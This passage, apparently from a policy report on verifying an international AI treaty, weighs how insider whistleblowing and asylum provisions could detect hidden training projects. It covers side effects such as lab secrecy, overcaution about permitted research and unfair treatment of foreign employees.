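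The Oxford group estimates that a crash program could make a few key data centers verifiable in about a year, while broader coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. States that wanted a treaty sooner would have to rely more on people. Multiplying the chances of evading each method overstates the benefit of using both if the same trick, such as using a small loyal team in an undeclared building, could defeat them both.

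The RAND view seems right for companies that cheat without their government's help and for state projects that depend on outside suppliers. The Oxford view seems right for a state that uses its own staff, buildings and existing chips.

### Side effects

Honest labs might become more secretive too. If any employee could start an international investigation, managers would have a reason to tell fewer people about large training runs and dangerous test results. Safety staff might then miss problems they would otherwise have caught. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring labs to show test results to a minimum number of safety staff, and inspectors could ask those staff whether they had seen the results.

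Labs might also avoid useful work that the treaty allows, for fear that someone would misunderstand it. In health care, Leder-Luis found no evidence that lawsuits over a spinal procedure called kyphoplasty had harmed patients by making providers too cautious. But AI labs may be more cautious than hospitals, because the boundary of forbidden research is less clear and the possible penalties are larger.

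Foreign employees could suffer most from efforts to prevent insider reports. A government hiding a project would see them as likely informants, since they may have another country to go to. Even governments with nothing to hide might exclude them from sensitive work, and American labs might distrust employees with family in China. Such treatment would be unfair to people who had done nothing wrong, and it would remove some of the witnesses most able to speak safely. A treaty could ban this discrimination at declared civilian labs, but governments would be very unlikely to accept the same rule for military projects.

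The promise of asylum could even keep a state from signing the treaty. Harack and colleagues warn that a whistleblower who defects to a rival could reveal every important secret they know, not just the violation. This is an example of the transparency-security tradeoff, in which information that proves compliance can also expose legitimate secrets. A state with many military secrets might reasonably fear that the treaty would encourage its best engineers to leave.

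Sending whistleblowers to a neutral country, an option the Oxford report mentions, would make the asylum clause easier to accept. The host could agree to let foreign intelligence services question them only about the violation, though other governments would have trouble checking whether it did. If China or the United States still refused to sign, the parties would do better to drop the clause than to give up the treaty. Few people on secret state projects would then dare to report, but warehouse clerks, builders and employees of private labs could still use the channel.
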